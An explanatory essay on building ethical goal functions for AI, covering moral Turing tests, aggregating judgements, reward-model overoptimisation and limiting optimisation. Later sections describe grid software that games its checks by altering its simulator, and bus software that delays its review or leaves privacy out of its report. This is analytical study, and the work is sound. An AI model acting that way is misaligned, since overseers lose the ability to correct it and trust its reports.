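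In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected to testing a machine's ethics by imitation. They argued that such a test leaves room for deception and poor reasoning, and may hold a machine to a lower standard than it could reach. They would rather verify how a system reasons, so that people can predict what it will do. This is especially important for a car or a bus, because the software's ability to write like a thoughtful human is little evidence that the brakes will engage.

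Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the answer. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, and showed them to 153 other people. These participants were paid for identifying the source correctly, and were right 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one. In difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed with the newer version's answers more than with people's. But overall they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had.

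A blind test hides whether an answer came from a person or a computer, so people judge it on its merits. Passengers will know that a computer is driving their bus, so the test doesn't measure how they will react on the road. A manufacturer could get excellent blind ratings and still face public anger, or lose a comparison that reveals the source only because people distrust machines.

Comparing a model with a professional ethicist is a harder test than comparing it with a student. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a similar comparison on twenty dilemmas from the column, in which researchers gave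 GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate so that style would not decide the result. However, the model may have been trained on Appiah's published answers. Readers may also prefer advice because they find it more agreeable, so an adviser who told people they had done nothing wrong would probably do well in such a survey.

*MoReBench* (2025) evaluates how models reason about moral questions as well as what they conclude. In the hospital case, such a test could give credit for noticing that the shock might endanger the patient, that she has asked a direct question, and that a doctor could answer it. A model could then score well with any of several reasonable conclusions. Somebody still has to choose what earns credit, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

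Most of these results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. A newer model might write better explanations or ignore the labels on the options. But researchers would still have to separate its judgement from its style, and decide whose judgements to compare with the model's.

### When most people are wrong

If researchers had built an ethical goal function in a slave-owning society two centuries ago, using the judgements of the people who were allowed to vote, it would probably have approved of slavery. It would have predicted new judgements by the same voters very well, and if nearly all of them agreed, the noise ceiling would have been close to 100%. Its approval of slavery would have counted as a success on all the accuracy tests above. Sampling other cultures would have exposed the problem only if people elsewhere disagreed and the researchers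 took their disagreement seriously.

Less extreme errors can get through in the same way. Gabriel points out that people who have lived with deprivation often come to expect little. Suppose a town asks residents how much a bus service matters to them, and those in a district that has never had one give it a low score. If the town allocated buses using a function that predicted these answers perfectly, it would keep sending them elsewhere. People also have preferences about how others should live, for instance about their neighbours' sexuality, and a machine that acted on these could restrict the neighbours' freedom.

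Describing people's moral views doesn't justify them, as a matter of logic as well as history. "Ninety percent of residents think the bus should wait" doesn't imply "the bus should wait" without another premise, such as that a public bus ought to do what most residents want. That premise is reasonable for a bus, since residents pay for it and share the road with it. A similar premise would be much less reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to treat members of an unpopular religion. In both cases the premise is a moral claim, which a survey can't establish.

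### Can the framework avoid moral assumptions?

Aliman and Kester could reply that augmented utilitarianism only helps a society build machines that reflect its judgements, and doesn't imply that those judgements are right. Similarly, an engineer can use a formula to work out how thick a bridge must be to carry lorries, but the formula doesn't imply that the town should build the bridge.

The comparison with steel fails because "society's judgements", unlike the strength of steel, has no definite meaning until somebody decides who belongs to the society. In the town with the buses, 60% of the people surveyed were drivers and 40% were cyclists, and the weighted sum selected Z, in which the bus waits behind the cyclist. Suppose half of the cyclists live just outside the town and the council decides to count only residents. Drivers then make up 75% of the people counted. The totals become 7.5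 for X, 5.75 for Y and 5.5 for Z, so the buses overtake with a small gap, although nobody has changed their mind. Each function could predict the views of its own population equally well, so accuracy can't show which population is the right one.

At the other extreme, designers can rely on a single person. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient who refuses treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied to each possible response and chose the one they judged right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all the ethicist's choices. It needed one answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Although the program described the ethicist's judgements, the people who selected that ethicist made a moral choice on behalf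 of every future patient.

Aliman and Kester leave such choices to society, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because society can't vote on who should vote until it has settled who takes part in that vote. Their framework is better described as a method that needs moral assumptions to be filled in than as a method that makes none.

### What else a machine could follow

Gabriel distinguishes six things that designers might want an AI system to follow, and finds a difficulty with each.

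| What the machine follows | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Instructions | It may take them too literally, as when everything King Midas touched turned to gold |
| Intentions | People can intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Preferences that behaviour reveals | People choose things that harm them, and their behaviour reveals little about rare emergencies |
| Preferences they would have if informed and rational | A well-informed, rational person may still want to hurt others |
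| Interests | Punishing an innocent scapegoat might serve most people's interests by preventing violence |
| Moral values | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

He favours the last because moral principles can combine the others. For example, a machine could follow a person's instructions unless this would harm someone else. An ethical goal function that researchers build from moral judgements belongs in the last row too and has the same difficulty.

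### Correcting people's judgements

One response is to keep people's judgements but remove the mistakes. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* begins with a transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning with a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was tired, could not review the patients' records, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A program that predicted this decision perfectly would reproduce the effects of fatigue and favouritism. The paper proposes instead predicting what the surgeon would decide if informed, rational and impartial.

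The idea comes partly from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can test such claims by giving different groups different amounts of information. If 60% of people with no briefing support a policy, but only 50% of those given a short briefing and 42% of those given a long one do, then ignorance of the facts evidently accounts for some of the support.

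Researchers can check for confusion by describing the same patients with three, six or nine features and seeing whether people's priorities change. They can reduce bias by withholding features that participants say should not count. In the team's preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count. Other features can still reveal the hidden ones, as a postcode often reveals race and wealth, so researchers also have to compare results across groups.

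This partly answers an objection to Aliman and Kester, that calling an influence a distortion requires a standard of good judgement, because here the participants supply the standard. People readily accuse their opponents of ignorance, confusion and bias, so they have little reason to object if someone checks their own judgements for the same faults.

But no real person is fully informed, so researchers can't directly test the method's predictions about fully informed people. They can only check how opinion changes as people learn more, and extrapolate. They may also mistake a good reason for confusion. Someone who cares more about a patient's children when there are nine features to consider may be overwhelmed, or may have noticed that the patient has no other relatives. A cruel person may also remain cruel after learning all the facts, as Gabriel's table suggests.

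*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* claims only that the resulting program can serve as a check on a surgeon's judgement. If the program's answer matches the surgeon's, the surgeon can be more confident, and if it differs, the surgeon has a reason to reconsider or ask a colleague. A driverless bus has nobody to reconsider a decision before it overtakes, so its designers would have to trust the corrected judgements much more.

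### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks that even finding the true moral theory would not solve the problem because, following Rawls, he holds that reasonable people will always have different beliefs about what is valuable. A designer who discovered the true theory could not convince everyone by evidence and argument, and would be imposing it on the rest. A designer who uses credences would also be imposing them, since other people may have reasonable credences of their own. Gabriel therefore looks for fair principles instead.

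He considers three ways to find them. One is to start from principles that already have wide support, such as human rights, which African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have defended for different reasons. The rights with the most support forbid harming people, but they give little guidance about anything else. For example, a rule against injuring anyone doesn't determine how far behind a cyclist a bus should wait. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

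Shared words can also conceal disagreement. Drivers and cyclists could both vote for "fair buses" and mean opposite things by "fair". Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they were converging on principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency but interpreted them very differently.

Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel expects them to want AI that is safe and under some human control, and perhaps AI that gives the greatest benefit to the worst off. In the town, the veil would remove self-interest by hiding whether someone was a driver or a cyclist, but it wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. A person who knew that 60% of residents were drivers might choose Z, which has the highest expected score at 6.4. A more cautious person might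 choose Y, because it guarantees at least 5.

Gabriel's third way is to add up people's views by a fair procedure, which raises the voting problems described earlier again. In 2025 he and Geoff Keeling argued that fair processes should produce the principles, so that developers can justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects. On this view, an auditor would measure how well the function predicts the town's judgements, and would also ask whether cyclists took part in choosing it and whether they can challenge it.

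Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people concerned have negotiated, instead of trying to satisfy human preferences in general. Patients, relatives and staff might agree more easily on how a hospital robot should answer questions about a death than on whether lying is wrong in general. But existing standards for a role can be bad. Doctors once commonly concealed cancer diagnoses from their patients, and a robot that learned their norms would have done the same.

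Yaacov proposes a system with a universal moral threshold that no culture could override. Above that threshold, the system would learn to weigh considerations in ways that suit each place. It would learn the threshold partly from cases where following a principle leads to a clearly indefensible result. The threshold would prevent a local majority from approving slavery, provided the people who chose the cases recognised slavery as indefensible.

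### Bounded morality

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, object to copying people's judgements because people have limited time, memory and information. Anyone making a moral decision has to choose how many people and relationships to consider, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences, which they call depth. In a simple version of their model, breadth *b* and depth *H* must satisfy:

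b + b × H ≤ B

B is the total amount of thinking available. If B is 1,000, someone who considers 10 people and relationships can look 99 steps ahead, but someone who considers 100 can look only 9 steps ahead.

The main example is a small online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads further if the connector is resentful too. The table shows the total welfare the moderator expects from each choice; scores closer to zero are better.

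| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector, which turns out worse by about 0.32, a loss that Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. Too little breadth has the same result. A moderator who puts the connector and the extremists in one category and treats them all alike cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead the moderator looks. A machine that copied these moderators would repeat their mistakes. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that designers should instead let a machine's moral reasoning expand as its computing power grows.

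This is a good argument against treating people's quick verdicts as the standard. But the regret of 0.32 matters only if you accept the welfare formula, which in this example penalises polarisation and differences of opinion between connected people. Someone who values open argument might reject that formula and see no loss. Kanwal and colleagues openly assume a fixed moral objective and don't argue for a particular one, so their method can't replace the process of choosing one.

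They also suggest that ethical theories are strategies for reasoning with limited resources. Deontologists, for example, save effort by using rules to discard most actions. Many deontologists would disagree, because they think a promise is binding even if unlimited calculation shows that breaking it would do more good.

People who share the same values may still disagree because one considers more people and the other looks further ahead. Researchers could test this by giving both sides more time and the same information. If their judgements converge, the disagreement was partly about reasoning. Otherwise, it is more likely to be about values, and more computing power won't resolve it.

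### Intuitions as evidence

All these alternatives still depend on people's moral judgements. Researchers who correct people's judgements have to start with some judgements, Yaacov's threshold depends on people recognising indefensible results, and critics reject a welfare formula because its implications seem wrong. The case against the machine that kills everyone to end unhappiness also rests on an intuition, though an extremely secure one.

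The best defence of using intuitions is that they are evidence of what is right but do not determine it. Similarly, a thermometer can be wrong, and people discover this by comparing it with other thermometers and with what they know about heat. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* takes a similar view of its idealised judgements, treating them as fallible but worth consulting. This view explains how a majority can be wrong and how its members can find out. Opponents of slavery could show that it violated judgements many slave owners already accepted, such as that it is cruel to take a child from its parents.

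Scientists can check thermometers against something other than opinion, but people can check moral intuitions only against other intuitions, so they may never discover a bias that everybody shares. This is a serious limitation, but some judgements are still better evidence than others. A judgement that changes when somebody renames the options deserves very little weight. Stronger evidence comes from judgements that people still hold after learning new information and seeing the question reworded, and that are shared across cultures by people with nothing to gain from them.

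When a function conflicts with an intuition, designers could check whether people keep the intuition after learning the facts and seeing the case described in several ways. The Utrecht function would kill a child who ran into the road rather than a blameless adult, which most people would probably find appalling. If they still found it appalling after this check, the designers would have good reason to change the function. They would have less reason if the reaction depended on a photograph of the child.

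Gabriel adds a practical reason to respect a community's moral beliefs, which would apply even if there were no moral facts. Shared morals help people cooperate, and a machine that ignored them could disrupt that cooperation. This reason is strongest for conventions such as who goes first at a narrow bridge, where almost any rule works if everyone follows it. It is much weaker when the shared belief is that some people don't matter morally.

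## What goes wrong when a machine optimises an imperfect moral objective?

A function can predict people's judgements very accurately and still lead a machine that maximises it to take terrible actions. Researchers test the function on cases that somebody has chosen, but the machine searches its options for the one with the highest score. An option can score highly because it is good or because the function overrates it. The more options the machine can search, the more likely it is to find one that the function badly overrates.

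This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An approximate ethical goal function is always a proxy, meaning a measurable objective that stands in for what people really want.

### Safety and privacy

Suppose a town has 10 units of money to spend on its self-driving buses. Spending x units on safety and y units on protecting camera footage of passengers is worth √x + √y to residents. The town currently spends 2 units on each and leaves 6 unspent. It then hands the budget to software whose goal function counts only safety.

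| | Safety | Privacy | Function's score | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Spare money goes to safety | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Half the privacy money goes to safety | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| All the privacy money goes to safety | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Best budget for residents | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

At first the software does what residents want. Once the spare money is gone, it can raise its score only by cutting spending on privacy, and residents lose more than they gain.

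A survey might never have revealed the fault. If every budget that researchers showed to residents had 2 units for privacy, a function that counted only safety would have ranked them all correctly. Its errors would have appeared only when the software changed the amount for privacy.

The final value of 3.16 is still better than the starting value, because privacy spending can't fall below zero. But suppose the software could also sell the footage and spend the proceeds on safety, and that residents valued each attribute at 1 − e^(−amount), which falls more and more steeply as the amount drops below zero. The total value would be 1.73 at the start, 1.00 with 10 units of safety and none of privacy, and −146 with 15 units of safety and −5 of privacy.

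### Omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this happens whenever certain conditions hold:

- People care about several attributes and always prefer more of each.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The function counts only some of the attributes, and more of those always raises the score.
- The machine eventually pushes the score as high as it can go.
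- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This is true, for example, if the attributes' values and costs add up separately, every attribute always costs something to increase, and further gains are worth less and less for what they cost.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the machine can leave people arbitrarily badly off, even if its objective counts 19 attributes out of 20. However low a level of value we choose, the machine will end up at or below it if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, whatever search method it uses.

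Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with an online platform whose value is the sum of its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A platform that maximised only revenue and engagement would get about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the total rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the platform maximised.

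Because of its condition about resources, the theorem doesn't apply to attributes that improve together. If gentle braking makes passengers both safer and more comfortable, a car can't gain safety by sacrificing their comfort, so leaving comfort out may do no harm. The theorem also describes an eventual outcome, which a machine with limited power may never reach.

### Reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model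 writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those the language model originally gave. α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the harm builds up. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 24 million would bring the true score back to zero, no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

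Some of the gap between the proxy score and the true score comes from luck. If a proxy score is the true score plus a random error that varies just as much, about half of any apparent gain will be error. The true score should still rise, but by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to proxies that fail on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

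Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a reward model as the truth also left out one source of error, because people's choices when labelling answers may not match what they want. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3 models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and they warned that the pattern might break down with more capable systems.

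Training a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for such methods, and correcting for answer length did not remove it.

### How much data would be enough?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

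√min(log M, K)

If developers train the proxy on M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm once K exceeds about log M. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Developers who started with a thousand comparisons would need a million to double the safe amount, and a trillion to double the achievable gain.

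Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the peak scores closely. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. But formulas in which the gain was proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

The theory behind the rule assumes that knowing how good one answer is doesn't help predict how good any other is. This is too pessimistic for an ethical goal function with a few weights, since one person's choice about a crash helps predict choices about many other crashes. But if such a short formula has no weight for something people care about, collecting more choices can't fix it.

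In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, and compare two extremes. A robot that acts without knowledge falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these extremes, so in their model the danger comes from competence.

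They prove that an objective must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version, the number of bits is at least:

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/g) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − g))]

- g is the share of outcomes that are good.
- v is the required probability of getting a good one.
- a is the probability that any particular outcome will be possible in the circumstances the machine meets. Dividing by a reflects the need for alternatives, because the designer doesn't know beforehand which good outcomes will be possible.

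If 1% of outcomes are good and people want at least a 50% chance of a good one, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. An answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit, and even the Moral Machine collected only 40 million decisions.

This calculation assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that are equally good. They argue that grouping changes little, because if one outcome in a group is impossible, the others probably are too. That depends on how broad the groups are. "Nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous variety of outcomes, and a bus can usually reach at least one of them. If a were 1/2, the same formula would require fewer than five bits. The examples of perverse instantiation suggest that broad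 rules leave dangerous gaps, but they don't show how many bits would close them.

Marklund and colleagues describe software that runs an energy grid and scores well for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the limits that trigger them. It also changes the simulator so its code keeps passing. Engineers could correct either fault once they knew about it, but they couldn't list every such fault in advance. They might discover these two through a blackout.

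Aliman and Kester propose scoring transitions, but this doesn't clearly avoid the theorem, because the theorem's outcomes can be whole histories of observations, which may include what the machine did.

### Ethical adversarial examples

A machine can find gaps in its goal function just by searching for high scores, but an attacker can look for them deliberately. Aliman and Kester call inputs chosen for this purpose ethical adversarial examples, by analogy with the altered images that fool image-recognition software. Some attacks distort the machine's perception, so that it scores the wrong facts. Others leave its perception accurate and exploit something missing from the function.

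Suppose the goal function for a fleet of delivery robots counts injuries, legality and delays, but not humiliation. Someone could order singing robots to a rival's funeral to humiliate the mourners. The robots would arrive on time, break no law and injure nobody, so the function would give the delivery a high score.

Aliman and Kester propose adding the missing knowledge, in line with their argument from requisite variety. This would help the robots at the funeral, but not a car whose camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. They acknowledge that attacks on perception would remain possible even with a good goal function.

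Publishing ethical goal functions, as has been recommended, also makes their gaps easier for both critics and attackers to find. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because a machine that maximises the function can find the same gaps without an attacker's help.

### Adding attributes and constraints

Adding privacy to the bus function with the right weight would solve the problem in the example, but each new attribute needs weights, and the Utrecht researchers already struggled to estimate them for six. The attributes designers leave out are often the hardest to measure. A platform can easily count clicks, but if it measures its community's well-being by the number of complaints, the simplest way to improve the score may be to hide the complaint form.

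A hard constraint requires less information, because nobody has to decide how much privacy is worth compared with safety. If a law reserved at least 2 units for privacy, the software would stop at 8 units for safety and 2 for privacy, where the value is only 5% below the maximum. But the software would never give privacy more than the minimum, even if the minimum were much too low, and a constraint protects only what legislators have thought of.

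Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter constraint, under which the machine must leave unchanged every attribute that its score omits. Any increase in a suitably designed score would then be a real gain, but the machine would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this constraint by penalising large changes to the world, but such a penalty could also discourage large improvements.

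### Limiting the search

Another remedy is to stop optimising before the harm outweighs the benefit. Stopping the bus software when the spare money ran out would also have given residents 4.24. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can do some good if designers limit optimisation by the right amount, but the proof doesn't specify that amount. Designers could have people judge the results as optimisation proceeds, but this is expensive, and with a powerful machine the warning might come too late.

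Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2016, the quantiliser. It starts with a trusted source of plans, such as records of human driving, and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1%. Suppose one plan in a million would be disastrous in a way the function misses. Even if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%, the chance of picking one is 1 in 10,000. If a disastrous plan had the highest score, a maximiser would pick it every time.

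That protection weakens with repetition. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the quantiliser would have a 63% chance of picking at least one disastrous plan. It also can't choose a plan that its source would never produce, so a flood-response system limited to what engineers had done before might never use the disused canal.

### Acting cautiously

Designers can also give a machine several plausible functions and let it act only when none of them scores the result as worse. Suppose the bus software has one function that counts only safety and another that counts both safety and privacy. Spending the spare money on safety raises both scores. Moving money out of privacy lowers the second score, so the software stops at 8 and 2.

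Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining several reward models, or scoring answers pessimistically, reduced overoptimisation. One of those studies concluded that combining reward models does not eliminate the problem. Functions built from the same survey are likely to omit the same things, so their agreement may be falsely reassuring. Even when caution works, a machine that consults many functions may end up doing very little, as it may under soft maximin.

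### Regular revision

People can also correct the function as they discover its faults. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a series of reviews. At each review, people see what the machine has done, then keep the function, replace it or switch the machine off.

If the machine might do unlimited damage before the next review, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing. If it instead wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it, they can include in its objective function whichever attributes currently give them the most value for the resources used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantees an improvement until the most valuable omitted attribute is worth as much per unit as the included ones.

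In the town, the first review might come when the budget is 8 for safety and 2 for privacy. An extra unit is worth twice as much spent on privacy as on safety, so the council switches to a function that counts only privacy. The software moves money back, and the value reaches its maximum of 4.47 at 5 and 5. If the next review is late and the budget has reached 2 for safety and 8 for privacy, the value will have fallen back to 4.24. Somebody also has to notice the loss of privacy in the first place, since the original function doesn't measure it.

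Revision can help language models in a similar way. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the true score by βd log *k*. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round.

### Could the machine prevent revision?

Revising the objective works only if the machine doesn't interfere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this as a requirement, but their model doesn't include a way to meet it.

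The bus software could have a reason to interfere with a review. Suppose it predicts that the review will lead to a budget split 5 and 5 between safety and privacy. Its current function scores that budget at 2.24, compared with 3.16 if all the money goes to safety. If the software can postpone the review, or leave privacy out of its report to the council, its function will give doing so a higher score. A fixed function and a prediction about what will happen after the review are enough to create this incentive, even without hostility or a survival instinct.

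Software that writes reports for its own reviewers could mislead the people who revise its goal function, while a car that only chooses how to steer over the next few seconds has no opportunity to do so. Designers can therefore reduce the risk by keeping the review process out of the machine's control and limiting how far ahead it plans, although a system that manages flood defences has to plan well ahead to be useful. Aliman and Kester suggest using a blockchain to protect the function from malevolent actors. This might also stop a machine from rewriting the function, but not from misleading the people who revise it.

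Uncertainty can give the machine a reason to allow revision. Suppose the software assigns a 50% probability to residents caring only about safety and 50% to their caring about both safety and privacy. Without a review, its best budget is 8 for safety and 2 for privacy, with an expected value of 3.54. If a review will reveal what residents want, it can spend all 10 on safety in the first case and 5 on each in the second, which raises the expected value to 3.82. Postponing the review would therefore lower its expected score.

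This incentive disappears if the software is already certain, if it gives no credence to the concern that reviewers want to add, or if it expects the reviewers to be mistaken. It is also weaker when residents change their minds than when the software has misunderstood them. Software that scores the future by residents' old values still has a reason to resist a function based on their new ones. The safeguard against manipulation discussed above, scoring actions by people's earlier views, could make this worse. Designers would need to distinguish changes of mind that the software caused from those that people reached on their own, which would be difficult if the software chose the news they read.
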